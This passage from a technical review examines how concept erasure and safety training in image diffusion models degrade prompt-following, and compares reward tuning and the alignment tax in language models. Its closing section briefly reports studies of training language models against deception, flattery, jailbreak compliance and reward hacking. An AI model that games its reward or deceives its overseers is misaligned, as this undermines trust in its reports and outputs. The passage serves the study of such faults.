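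The same problem affects the comparison between concepts. All five of dog's neighbours are kinds of dog, four of bear's five are bears, four of horse's seven are horses, and one of cat's five, kitten, is a cat. The share of neighbours that belong to the erased category rises in the same order as $\kappa$, so STEREO's results could reflect category membership as much as overlap inside the network. Cat gives clearer evidence of unwanted damage, because its other neighbours are lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs, and STEREO still lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy across all five neighbours.

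Wang and colleagues added five more targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) and tested four methods on them. Almost all the neighbours are kinds of the target, so category membership varies less. The average neighbour score was 65.0 for snake ($\kappa = 0.37$) and 58.8 for car ($\kappa = 0.83$). Damage still rose with overlap, but by much less than in STEREO's first five results. The methods also erased these targets to very different degrees, which makes their average hard to interpret.

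They then measured movement inside the network, which is what the theorem is about. STEREO moved the neighbours of castle by 76 on average and those of dog by 257. If a method causes exactly the minimum movement, $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ divided by the movement should give the same $L$ for every concept. STEREO's values were all between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which looks like strong support.

However, this test is much weaker than it first appears, because the theorem requires $\kappa$ and the movements to come from the same layer. The values of $\kappa$ came from the middle of the network and the movements from a later layer. Wang and colleagues also give $\kappa$ for the later layer, 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those values, $L$ ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050, so the close agreement disappears.

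### SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues also tried ESD on two newer models, erasing cat, castle and dog from each.

| Model | Erased concept | Target removed | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Cat | 99% | 90.9 |
| SDXL | Castle | 91% | 85.0 |
| SDXL | Dog | 77% | 77.1 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Cat | 83% | 37.8 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Castle | 85% | 40.5 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Dog | 78% | 35.6 |

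On SDXL, neighbours again suffered more when overlap was higher ($\kappa$ was 0.65 for cat, 0.72 for castle and 0.92 for dog), but three concepts and one method are too few to establish a trend. For cat and castle, ESD removed the target more than 90% of the time and kept a score above 80 on neighbours, despite fairly high overlap. No method reached those thresholds on average on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SDXL results weaken the claim that a method cannot do well on both measures when concepts are entangled.

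The damage was far greater in FLUX. With ESD, neighbours scored only about 36 to 41, while unrelated objects stayed above 95. Wang and colleagues could not test whether overlap caused this, because their estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. The results for castle were almost as bad as those for dog.

These results are some of the best evidence so far that erasure can badly damage a newer model's ability to draw related objects. They don't show that FLUX is inherently more fragile, since each model needed a different version of ESD with its own training settings. They also don't cover counts, colours or arrangements.

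### Can better methods protect the neighbours?

One remedy is to penalize changes to specified neighbouring concepts during erasure. Amara and colleagues tried this by protecting concepts such as tiger and panther while erasing "cat". In their example images, the neighbours improved but still had visible flaws, and cats gradually reappeared as they protected more neighbours. Protecting unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not help. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving its neighbours, although Amara and colleagues demonstrated it with examples rather than counts.

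George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, are more optimistic. They studied removing concepts from a model one after another, as an operator might need to do when new copyright or privacy requests arrive. Most existing methods collapsed after three to five removals, which they attribute partly to unnecessarily large edits. Many methods redirect every prompt about the erased concept to the same replacement, whatever else the prompt contains.

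Their method, LACU, chooses a separate replacement for each prompt. A prompt for a sliced apple on a cutting board might become one for a sliced red fruit on the same board. To find the closest replacement, LACU compares the noise that the model predicts for two prompts $p_a$ and $p_b$ on the same $K$ noisy images:

$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\epsilon(z_k,t_k,p_a)-\epsilon(z_k,t_k,p_b)\big\|^2$$

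A small distance means the model already treats the prompts alike, so redirecting one to the other requires only a small change. LACU uses the same distance to find the concepts closest to the erased one, then trains the altered model to keep handling them as before. George and colleagues report that this kept the model stable over ten removals and preserved related and general concepts better than recent alternatives.

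This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum amount of movement but allows methods to exceed it by different amounts. Like the gap between CPE and STEREO, it suggests that much of the damage in earlier experiments came from how the methods worked. How much damage would remain with the best possible method is still unknown, because no one has a reliable estimate of that minimum.

The evidence is even weaker for safety training. Wang and colleagues did not test harmful content, and the theorem does not explain why removing nudity from a model would make it draw the wrong number of vases.

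## What changes inside the model, and whether the loss can be repaired

Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost prompt-following to the text encoder, which turns each prompt into the embeddings that the denoising network uses. They argue that safety training pushes the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together and changes which prompts lie near each other, an effect they call semantic collapse. The network then receives less of the information that distinguishes a prompt for two dogs from a prompt for three.

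### Measuring collapse

The first measure is embedding spread. Take $B$ harmless prompts, scale each embedding $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}$ to length 1, and let $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ be their average. The spread is the average squared distance from that average:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\mathbf{z}^{(i)}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}\big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{R}_s = \frac{S_\theta}{S_0}$$

The embedding spread ratio $\mathcal{R}_s$ divides the aligned model's spread $S_\theta$ by the base model's spread $S_0$. A ratio below 1 means the prompts have moved closer together. Because every vector has length 1, the spread equals $1-\|\bar{\mathbf{z}}\|^2$, which is easier to calculate by hand.

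The second measure compares neighbours. For each prompt, list the $K$ most similar prompts according to the base encoder, $N_i$, and according to the aligned encoder, $N'_i$. The Jaccard overlap is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J_i = \frac{|N_i \cap N'_i|}{|N_i \cup N'_i|}$$

Suppose there are four prompts, and each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds:

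| Prompt | Base embedding | Aligned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Three dogs | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Two cats | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Three cats | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The base embeddings average (0.56, 0.56), so their spread is $1 - 0.56^2 - 0.56^2 = 0.373$. The aligned embeddings average (0.84, 0.42), so their spread is 0.118, and the ratio of aligned to base spread is 0.32.

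For the overlap, let $K$ be 2. In the base model, the two prompts nearest to "three dogs" are "two dogs" and "two cats". In the aligned model, they are "three cats" and "two cats". The two lists contain three distinct prompts and share one, so the overlap is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for "two cats" and 1 for the other two prompts, so the average is 0.67. If $K$ were 1, the average would be 0 because every prompt has a new nearest neighbour. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $K$.

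Either measure can change without the other. If "three dogs" and "two cats" swapped their base embeddings, the spread would stay the same while the neighbours changed.

### How well the measures follow the loss

Yousaf and colleagues computed both measures on the TIFA prompts. The table compares the base model to three models with retrained text encoders, including SAGE, the group's repaired version of DES.

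| Model | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76.3 |
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

Models with more contraction tend to have lower TIFA scores, and Yousaf and colleagues report the same trend for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. But there are too few models to establish how strong the relationship is. A straight line through the base model and DES passes almost exactly through SAGE, but it predicts 69.5 for AdvUnlearn, which scored 63.1. If that line held, contraction would account for only about half of AdvUnlearn's loss.

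Neighbour overlap tracks TIFA scores less closely. DES and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same overlap, although their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points. SAGE's overlap is also far from 1, even though SAGE almost matches the base model on TIFA. Some of the changes in neighbours may be harmless, since many TIFA prompts are everyday captions and one close match can replace another without loss of meaning.

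A separate check on 400 TIFA prompts compared the distances between every pair of prompts before and after alignment. The rank correlation was 0.343 for DES and 0.649 for SAGE. SAGE therefore preserved the relative distances better, but a model can apparently still follow prompts after those distances change considerably.

Yousaf and colleagues also compared categories of TIFA questions within DES. Across about eleven categories, the loss in TIFA points correlated at −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap, with $K$ set to 5. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss.

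With only eleven categories, the correlations are very uncertain. The categories are not independent samples, because one prompt can supply questions to several of them. If they were, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.54 to −0.96 for spread and from −0.65 to −0.97 for overlap. The correlations may also depend heavily on food, which accounts for more than half of the variation in the losses, while seven of the other ten categories lost between 4 and 7 points.

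Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause. Training that greatly changes the encoder could contract the embeddings, change which embeddings are neighbours, and damage the pictures without the first two effects causing the third.

Spread and overlap also leave out much of what the denoising network receives. The encoder produces one embedding for each token (a word or part of a word), and cross-attention uses the whole sequence (*SPQR*, 2025). Both measures reduce each prompt to a single vector. They also ignore that vector's length, although *SafeText* (2025) found that image quality for safe prompts depends on both the length and the direction of the embedding.

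This makes the link to attribute binding weaker than Yousaf and colleagues suggest. They take high overlap as a sign that the model still binds attributes to the right subjects. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP often treats a caption much like a bag of words. The prompts "a blue book on a red book" and "a red book on a blue book" could therefore remain neighbours whether or not the model can tell them apart.

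### Why protecting prompts one at a time is not enough

Most methods that retrain the encoder already include a loss to protect harmless prompts. It compares each prompt's new embedding with its old one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big)$$

Here $T_0$ is the original encoder and $T_\theta$ is the one being trained. If this loss reached zero, every embedding would point in its original direction and all the relations between prompts would stay the same. In practice, the safety loss works against this one, so some error remains. The formula doesn't measure how the errors on different prompts combine.

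Suppose "three dogs" lies 10° from "two dogs" on one side and "two cats" lies 12° from it on the other. If training moves "three dogs" 2° further away and "two cats" 2° closer, the nearest neighbour of "two dogs" changes from "three dogs" to "two cats". The loss for each moved prompt is $1-\cos 2° = 0.0006$. If all three prompts turned 10° in the same direction, each would incur a loss of 0.015, about 25 times as much, even though the angles between them would stay the same.

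Preserving the relations between embeddings is not enough on its own either. The denoising network stays fixed during this training and learned to generate images from the old embeddings, so rotating all the embeddings together would preserve their relations but could still spoil the images. A sensible repair therefore has to keep the prompt-by-prompt loss and add a term that preserves the relations.

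Ahn and Jung add a second term to the safe loss in DES. This term shifts the new embedding along the "nudity" direction and compares the result with the old embedding. It is smallest when the new embedding equals the old one minus that shift, so it conflicts with the first term. Ahn and Jung did this on purpose, to hold clearly safe prompts in place and leave ambiguous ones freer to move.

They also report that safe embeddings "maintain their positions" after training, which seems to contradict the finding of collapse. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Such plots keep close neighbours roughly together but do not preserve distances, so a 20% loss of spread could easily be invisible. When Yousaf and colleagues tracked DES during training, the spread of its embeddings fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

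### The two losses in SAGE

SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) trains the encoder the same way as DES but adds two losses intended to prevent contraction and changes in neighbours. If these changes cause the damage, preventing them should restore the model's ability to follow prompts. Testing this gives stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

The first addition, embedding spread preservation, compares the spread of a batch of harmless prompts under the two encoders:

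$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESP}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

In the example with dogs and cats, the penalty would be $0.373-0.118=0.255$, and training would push the prompts apart. The penalty is zero whenever the new spread is at least as large as the old one. Yousaf and colleagues also tried penalizing both expansion and contraction. In a smaller test, that version had an average attack success rate of 2.4% and a CLIPScore of 25.9, compared with 1.1% and 26.4 for the version that penalizes only contraction.

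The second addition, local structure alignment, protects the relations between similar prompts in four steps:

1. For each harmless prompt in the batch, find the 15 most similar prompts according to the base encoder.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each of these pairs under both encoders, after adding the base model's embedding of "nudity" to every embedding from the new encoder.
3. Rescale each encoder's list of similarities to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
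4. Multiply the matching entries of the two lists, average the products, and subtract the result from 1.

Written out, with $m$ for the number of pairs and $x_k$ and $y_k$ for the rescaled similarities of pair $k$ under the new and the original encoder, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSA}} = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_k\,y_k$$

After the rescaling, the average product is the correlation between the two lists. The loss is zero if the pairs that were most similar before are still the most similar, in the same proportions. Because a correlation is unaffected by overall scale, this loss does not directly prevent all the similarities from rising together, so the spread loss could help.

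Step 2 adds "nudity" because many harmless prompts already resemble it slightly, so restoring their old relations could bring back some unsafe content. Without that step, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3%. But the rate also varied between 1.1% and 4.1%, with no clear pattern, when Yousaf and colleagues changed only the number of neighbours. They chose 15 neighbours because that gave the lowest rate, and they tested at most 250 prompts from each set. The benefit of adding "nudity" is therefore uncertain.

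#### Results with one loss or both

| Version | TIFA | CLIPScore | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, neither loss | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| Spread loss only | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| Local structure loss only | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| Both losses (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

Either loss alone recovers most of what DES lost, and the local structure loss brings TIFA to within 0.3 points of the base model. Yousaf and colleagues recommend using both losses for the balance of safety and utility, since adding the spread loss lowers the attack success rate from 1.7% to 1.2%. They also credit the combination with the highest utility, based on its CLIPScore of 26.4, but the local structure loss alone scores higher on TIFA, the test they advocate.

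Both differences are too small to clearly favour either version. The 0.6-point gap on TIFA is about as large as the standard error of one model's average, and the safety gap on one of the attack sets is a single prompt.

They do show that DES's loss was mostly avoidable on this model. SAGE's gains also extend to other tests:

| Test | Base model | DES | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA, food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 83.5 |
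| TIFA, counting | 63.6 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| GenEval, two objects | 34.9 | 30.1 | 34.4 |
| GenEval, counting | 36.9 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| DPG-Bench, long prompts | 56.1 | 44.5 | 53.0 |

Food recovered almost completely, but counting recovered only about half its loss or less. On T2I-CompBench++, SAGE's average was about 1% above the base model's. SAGE also resisted an attack designed with full access to the model. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker flagged 1.3% of SAGE's images as unsafe, compared with 6.8% for AdvUnlearn and 84.5% for the base model, though the gap between SAGE and AdvUnlearn was smaller with two other classifiers.

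The experiment does not establish that SAGE works by preserving geometry. Both added losses also discourage the encoder from changing in general, and a heavier prompt-by-prompt loss might do the same. The ablation does not include a version of DES with that heavier loss. It also omits the spread ratio and neighbour overlap for the versions with only one added loss, so we cannot tell whether each loss improved TIFA through the property it was meant to protect.

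### A weaker repair on Stable Diffusion 2.1

Yousaf and colleagues repeated the TIFA test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared SAGE with AlignGuard. *AlignGuard* describes a method that trains small add-ons on pairs of harmful and safe images using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred image in each pair.

| Model | TIFA | Food | Objects | Counting | Average attack success rate |
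|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (2.1) | 79.1 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 69.7 | |
| AlignGuard | 75.9 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 36.5% |
| SAGE | 75.7 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 67.8 | 12.2% |

SAGE lost 3.4 points here, compared with 0.9 on version 1.4. Its largest loss was 6.5 points on food, up from 0.6 on version 1.4. It scored about the same as AlignGuard on TIFA and was much safer than AlignGuard. However, it was much less safe than on version 1.4, where attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time.

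This comparison is weak evidence for or against the theory because the paper omits two results for version 2.1. It does not report how DES performed, so SAGE may have repaired a large loss or almost none. It also does not report the spread ratio. If SAGE kept the ratio near 1 and still lost 3.4 points, that would count against the idea that preserving geometry is enough. If the ratio fell, the training losses may only have needed different settings.

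Removing more kinds of content may also weaken the repair. On version 1.5, the base model had a CLIPScore of 26.5. SAGE scored 26.3 when Yousaf and colleagues trained it to remove only sexual content, and 24.9 when they trained it to suppress violence and other unsafe material. They did not run TIFA after the broader training. On version 1.4, STEREO had a similar CLIPScore of 24.6 and had lost 6.4 points on TIFA, so a substantial TIFA loss seems likely for the broader SAGE model too.

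### Losses when the text encoder has not changed

MACE, RECE, STEREO and SLD all leave the text encoder unchanged, so their spread ratio and neighbour overlap are exactly 1. All four still scored below the base model on TIFA, and semantic collapse cannot explain these losses. MACE lost slightly more than AdvUnlearn, which retrains the encoder. Yousaf and colleagues accept that their repair does not apply to such methods and describe damage to the denoising network as a separate problem.

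The most obvious alternative is damage to cross-attention. In these layers, two weight matrices turn each token's embedding into a key and a value. The key determines which parts of the image the token affects, and the value determines what it contributes there. If an edit changes either matrix, the same embedding can affect the image differently.

According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE makes such an edit by listing some concepts to change and others to preserve, then solving directly for new matrices that fit both lists as well as possible. The matrices usually cannot fit both lists exactly. *SPEED* (2025) reports that the error on preserved concepts has a lower bound above zero, and that these errors add up as the method erases more concepts.

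Some direct evidence suggests that cross-attention drives the change in a model's behaviour. In *SPARE* (2026), training replaced gas pumps with garbage trucks. The attention map for "gas pump" had already changed at the first denoising step, before the image had any recognisable content. Saha and colleagues found that attention scattered across irrelevant regions when erasure failed and stayed concentrated when it succeeded. Both studies used prompts that named the erased concept, so neither shows whether attention changes for the objects in a harmless prompt.

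The best way to separate the two explanations would be to apply the same training to each part of the model, as Zhang and colleagues did with AdvUnlearn. Training the denoising network gave an FID of 19.88 and an attack success rate of 64.79%, while training the text encoder gave an FID of 19.34 and an attack success rate of 21.13%. Training the encoder removed nudity more effectively, with about the same effect on image quality. But FID is a poor guide to prompt-following, and they did not run a structured test of it on both versions.

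The text encoder and cross-attention may also contribute to this failure. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) found that a technique for erasing concepts from varied prompts often made the model forget far too much when applied to attention layers. The paper attributes this to the text encoder, which gives even an empty prompt a meaningful embedding.

Other work confirms that text embeddings affect attribute binding, whatever role collapse plays. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024), a linear layer trained to adjust the encoder's output improved colour, texture and shape binding on Stable Diffusion 2. The approach also helped two models with a different kind of text encoder. It is therefore plausible that other changes to the embeddings would harm binding.

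### Repairs outside the encoder

Since some of the damage lies in cross-attention, several teams have tried to limit it there. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives a condition under which an edit has no effect on chosen concepts. Put the embeddings to protect into the columns of a matrix $C$, and let $\Delta W$ be the change to a weight matrix $W_0$. If $\Delta W C = 0$, then for any combination $v = Ca$ of the protected embeddings,

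$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,v = W_0 v + \Delta W C a = W_0 v$$

so the layer treats $v$ exactly as before. The guarantee covers only the listed embeddings and their combinations. A longer list protects more prompts but leaves fewer directions in which to edit, and if the target is itself a combination of protected embeddings, the edit cannot touch it. This resembles the limit that Wang and colleagues derived from overlap between concepts.

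In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman et al. (2026) leave the weights unchanged and alter the values during generation. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the part of each value that points in the target concept's direction. Upman et al.'s method, CARE, first adjusts that direction using the covariance of the concepts to be kept, to remove less of the features those concepts share with the target.

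The repair most relevant to the failures with vases and books works on pairs of words. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) makes small corrections to the embeddings during the early denoising steps, while the layout and the links between words and regions are still forming. One part of the correction pulls each adjective and its noun together if both are meant to survive the erasure. Another pushes the surviving words away from what remains of the erased concept. Unlike SAGE, this method targets attribute binding directly, but it needs extra computation for every image.

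No independent team appears to have tested semantic collapse yet. *eval-unlearn* would make a wider comparison easier, because it brings twelve erasure methods into one framework with nine metrics for erasure, resistance to attack, image quality and the retention of other concepts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also provide the repaired encoder's weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on *SAGE*, a Hugging Face model page. A simple first test, with no safety training, would be to pull the base model's embeddings towards their average until the spread ratio reaches 0.80, then see whether TIFA falls by close to the 4.7 points that DES lost.

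## Reward-tuned image models and aligned language models

Besides removing unsafe content, developers align image models to produce pictures that people prefer, and language models to resist manipulation or admit uncertainty. If the pattern in safety-aligned image models is general, each of these models' coarse scores should stay about the same after training while its constraint score falls.

### How preference and reward tuning works

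Preference tuning uses pairs of images made for the same prompt, one of which people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual training objective for diffusion models. Let $e_\theta(I)$ be the tuned network's error when it predicts the noise in a noisy copy of image $I$, and $e_0(I)$ the base network's error on the same copy. For a preferred image $I^w$ and a rejected one $I^l$, the loss is

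$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-k\big[(e_\theta(I^w)-e_0(I^w))-(e_\theta(I^l)-e_0(I^l))\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $k$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the network's error on the preferred image drops relative to its error on the rejected one, with the base network as the reference point. Ruan and colleagues adapt this to safety with pairs of harmful and safe images, as in AlignGuard, and add pairs made from harmless prompts to limit the damage to ordinary pictures.

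People who compare images for preference tuning judge each image as a whole. If they prefer a beautiful picture of two vases to a dull picture of three, training favours the beautiful one even when the prompt asked for three. Preference tuning could therefore raise a model's overall scores while lowering its scores on specific constraints, such as the number of objects.

Reward tuning, which Kumar and colleagues used in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, replaces the pairs with an automatic scorer that gives a reward $R_i$ to each image in a group made for the same prompt. In the common method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training signal for each image is its advantage, or how far its reward lies from the group's average:

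$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Its effect on composition depends on whether the scorer measures composition.

### When composition is the reward

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used GenEval's own scoring program as the reward for tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a much newer model than version 1.4. This flow-matching model predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Such a model normally makes the same image every time it starts from the same noise, so they added randomness at each step to make the images in a group differ.

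For counting, the reward is $1-|n-N|/N$, where $N$ is the requested number of objects and $n$ is the number in the image. Suppose the prompt asks for three vases and the model draws four images, with three, two, four and six vases. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, and the advantages are 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training slightly reinforces the images with two and four vases because their rewards are above the group's average, although a strict test would fail both. As the model improves, the average rises and only exact counts stay above it. For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or place.

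Liu and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base model. At each step, this Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' predictions:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \propto \|v_\theta(x_t,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the tuned model's predicted direction and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's. The penalty discourages all change, so it partly protects abilities that the reward does not measure.

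GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. In a separate task that rewarded the accurate rendering of written words, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues checked for side effects on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training templates. On DrawBench, automatic image-quality scores stayed nearly the same, and scores from models that predict human preferences improved.

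This counts against a general rule that alignment damages composition. Kumar and colleagues' safety method had already raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score by almost six points, but Flow-GRPO's gain is more than five times as large and was on a newer model.

The size of the gain still calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and concentrated on the categories where the base model was weakest. For every prompt about two objects, they used seven about position, five about counting and three about attribute binding. They removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions that only reversed the order of the objects, but the two sets still share templates. The same program computed the rewards and the final score, so the model may have learned some of its quirks. GenEval's results also match human judgement less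 closely for newer models.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, tested more broadly. Their method, CompGen, builds prompts from lists of objects, attributes and relations, and controls their difficulty with a formula:

$$\text{difficulty} = |O|\cdot\max\!\Big(1,\frac{|A|}{|O|}\Big)\cdot\max\!\Big(1,\frac{|R|}{|O|}\Big)$$

where $|O|$, $|A|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations. "A small blue book sitting on a large red book" has two objects, four attributes and one relation, so its difficulty is $2\times2\times1=4$. The reward comes from yes-or-no questions about each object, count, attribute and relation. A vision-language model looks at the image, and the average probability it gives to "yes" becomes the reward. Training works best when it moves from easy prompts to hard ones, or follows a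 similar planned schedule, instead of mixing them at random.

CompGen improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 by an average of 11.72% over five structured tests, including GenEval, TIFA and an earlier version of T2I-CompBench++. It also improved SimpleAR, which builds images piece by piece, by 7.61%. Most erasure methods made the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4 worse at composition, but CompGen's result shows that further training can improve the older architecture. CompGen's reward resembles TIFA's scoring, which may account for some of the gain.

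#### A steady quality score

In Flow-GRPO, GenEval accuracy rose by 32 points while automatic quality scores barely moved. Such scores could presumably stay flat through a large loss of accuracy too. This inference is loose, because the quality scores came from DrawBench and the accuracy from GenEval's templates.

When Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward and left out the KL penalty, image quality did not fall but visual diversity collapsed. The quality scores did not reflect this loss, and no evaluation based on single images would, since each picture can look fine on its own. The collapse resembles the failure of SalUn, which drew similar backgrounds for different prompts, but SalUn's coarse scores were visibly worse. Liu and colleagues report that training with a suitable KL penalty prevents the collapse and reaches the same reward, though it takes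 longer.

### What further rewards cost

A developer usually wants several things from one model, such as correct composition, readable text and attractive pictures. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95, text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. Liu and colleagues used a different reward for each task, so these scores do not show a single model doing well at all three.

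In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined the rewards on the same base model, adding text accuracy, PickScore and DeQA (a measure of image quality) to the GenEval reward one at a time.

| Rewards used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and text | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GenEval, text and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
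| GenEval, text, PickScore and DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Adding the two overall scores, PickScore and DeQA, lowered the GenEval score by 16 points and text accuracy by eight. This is the reward-tuning result most like the pattern in safety-aligned models, since the model followed prompts less well as training put more weight on general appeal. But every version still beat the base model on both tests. The comparison also does not list PickScore or DeQA values, so it does not show whether the overall scores stayed steady or improved.

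Fang and colleagues blame interference between the rewards. If training changes the model's parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, another ability $J_k$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta J_k \approx \nabla J_k \cdot \Delta\theta$$

where $\nabla J_k$ is the direction in which that ability improves fastest. When the product is negative, a step that makes pictures more attractive also makes counts or positions less accurate. The formula explains how interference could happen, but the falling scores alone don't show that it did. Each extra reward also takes up part of the training, so the model may simply have had less practice at composition.

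Fang and colleagues report that training on one reward severely degrades other abilities, while Liu and colleagues found little degradation from the same method. In the table above, training on GenEval alone slightly raised text accuracy, from 0.59 to 0.65. This fits Liu and colleagues' account better, but text rendering is only one of the other abilities.

Much of the loss from combining rewards seems avoidable. Fang and colleagues trained a separate specialist model for each reward and one student model to copy them. The student generates an image for each prompt, and the relevant specialist model provides the direction it would have taken at every step. The student reached 92% on GenEval and 94% on text accuracy, close to or above what single-reward training achieves. Like SAGE's repair of DES, this suggests that some losses come from the training method rather than the goal itself.

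### The alignment tax

Researchers became concerned about side effects in language models earlier than in image models. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and found that the new model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of the original training text into the preference training.

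In that early result, InstructGPT's general benchmark scores fell, but it more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. This is nearly the reverse of the illusion of high utility. Researchers could see the decline because it appeared on the tests they normally used.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) introduced MathIF, a test of whether models follow a user's instructions while solving maths problems. It found that training models to reason, whether on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, often made them worse at following instructions, as did longer chains of reasoning. A developer who looked only at the rising maths scores would miss this decline. However, the training was meant to improve reasoning, not safety or fit with human preferences, so it differs from the alignment studied here.

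### Ten safety-trained language models

The closest match in language models is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents invented training methods to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents tried many methods for each fault, and the paper reports the best.

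A method also had to pass a capability check with three tests:

- **MMLU** has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Chen and colleagues used 300 of them and recorded which answer letter the model considered most likely.
- **GSM8K** has school maths problems. They used 200 and checked only the last number in the model's answer.
- **IFEval** has prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. They used 200 prompts with 302 instructions in total. A response counted as correct only if it obeyed every instruction in its prompt.

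Here, MMLU and GSM8K are the coarse scores, and IFEval is the constraint test. IFEval measures the share of prompts for which the model follows every instruction, so a response that breaks one instruction fails.

MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten reported models, and GSM8K scores did so in seven. The largest GSM8K drop that Chen and colleagues single out is 10.0 points, after training against reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. IFEval scores fell in all ten models, with drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points in the five covering prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

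All these models passed the check, which rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval of its score lies entirely below the base model's interval. With 200 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, each interval extends about seven points each way, so two intervals can overlap even when the scores are more than ten points apart. Chen and colleagues estimate that the smallest drop the check can detect in practice is roughly 11 to 13 points, and they acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

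#### How firm the result is

No single fall is conclusive. In an ordinary test comparing two independent samples of 200, a difference must be about ten points to be statistically significant, so the five largest falls are borderline.

The fact that all ten scores fell is more persuasive. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten models come from only five base models and were all tested on the same 200 prompts. If one base model's score was high by chance, every model trained from it would appear to fall. Counting each base model only once, the chance is one in 32. The five largest falls involve four different base models, so a single inflated baseline is an unlikely explanation.

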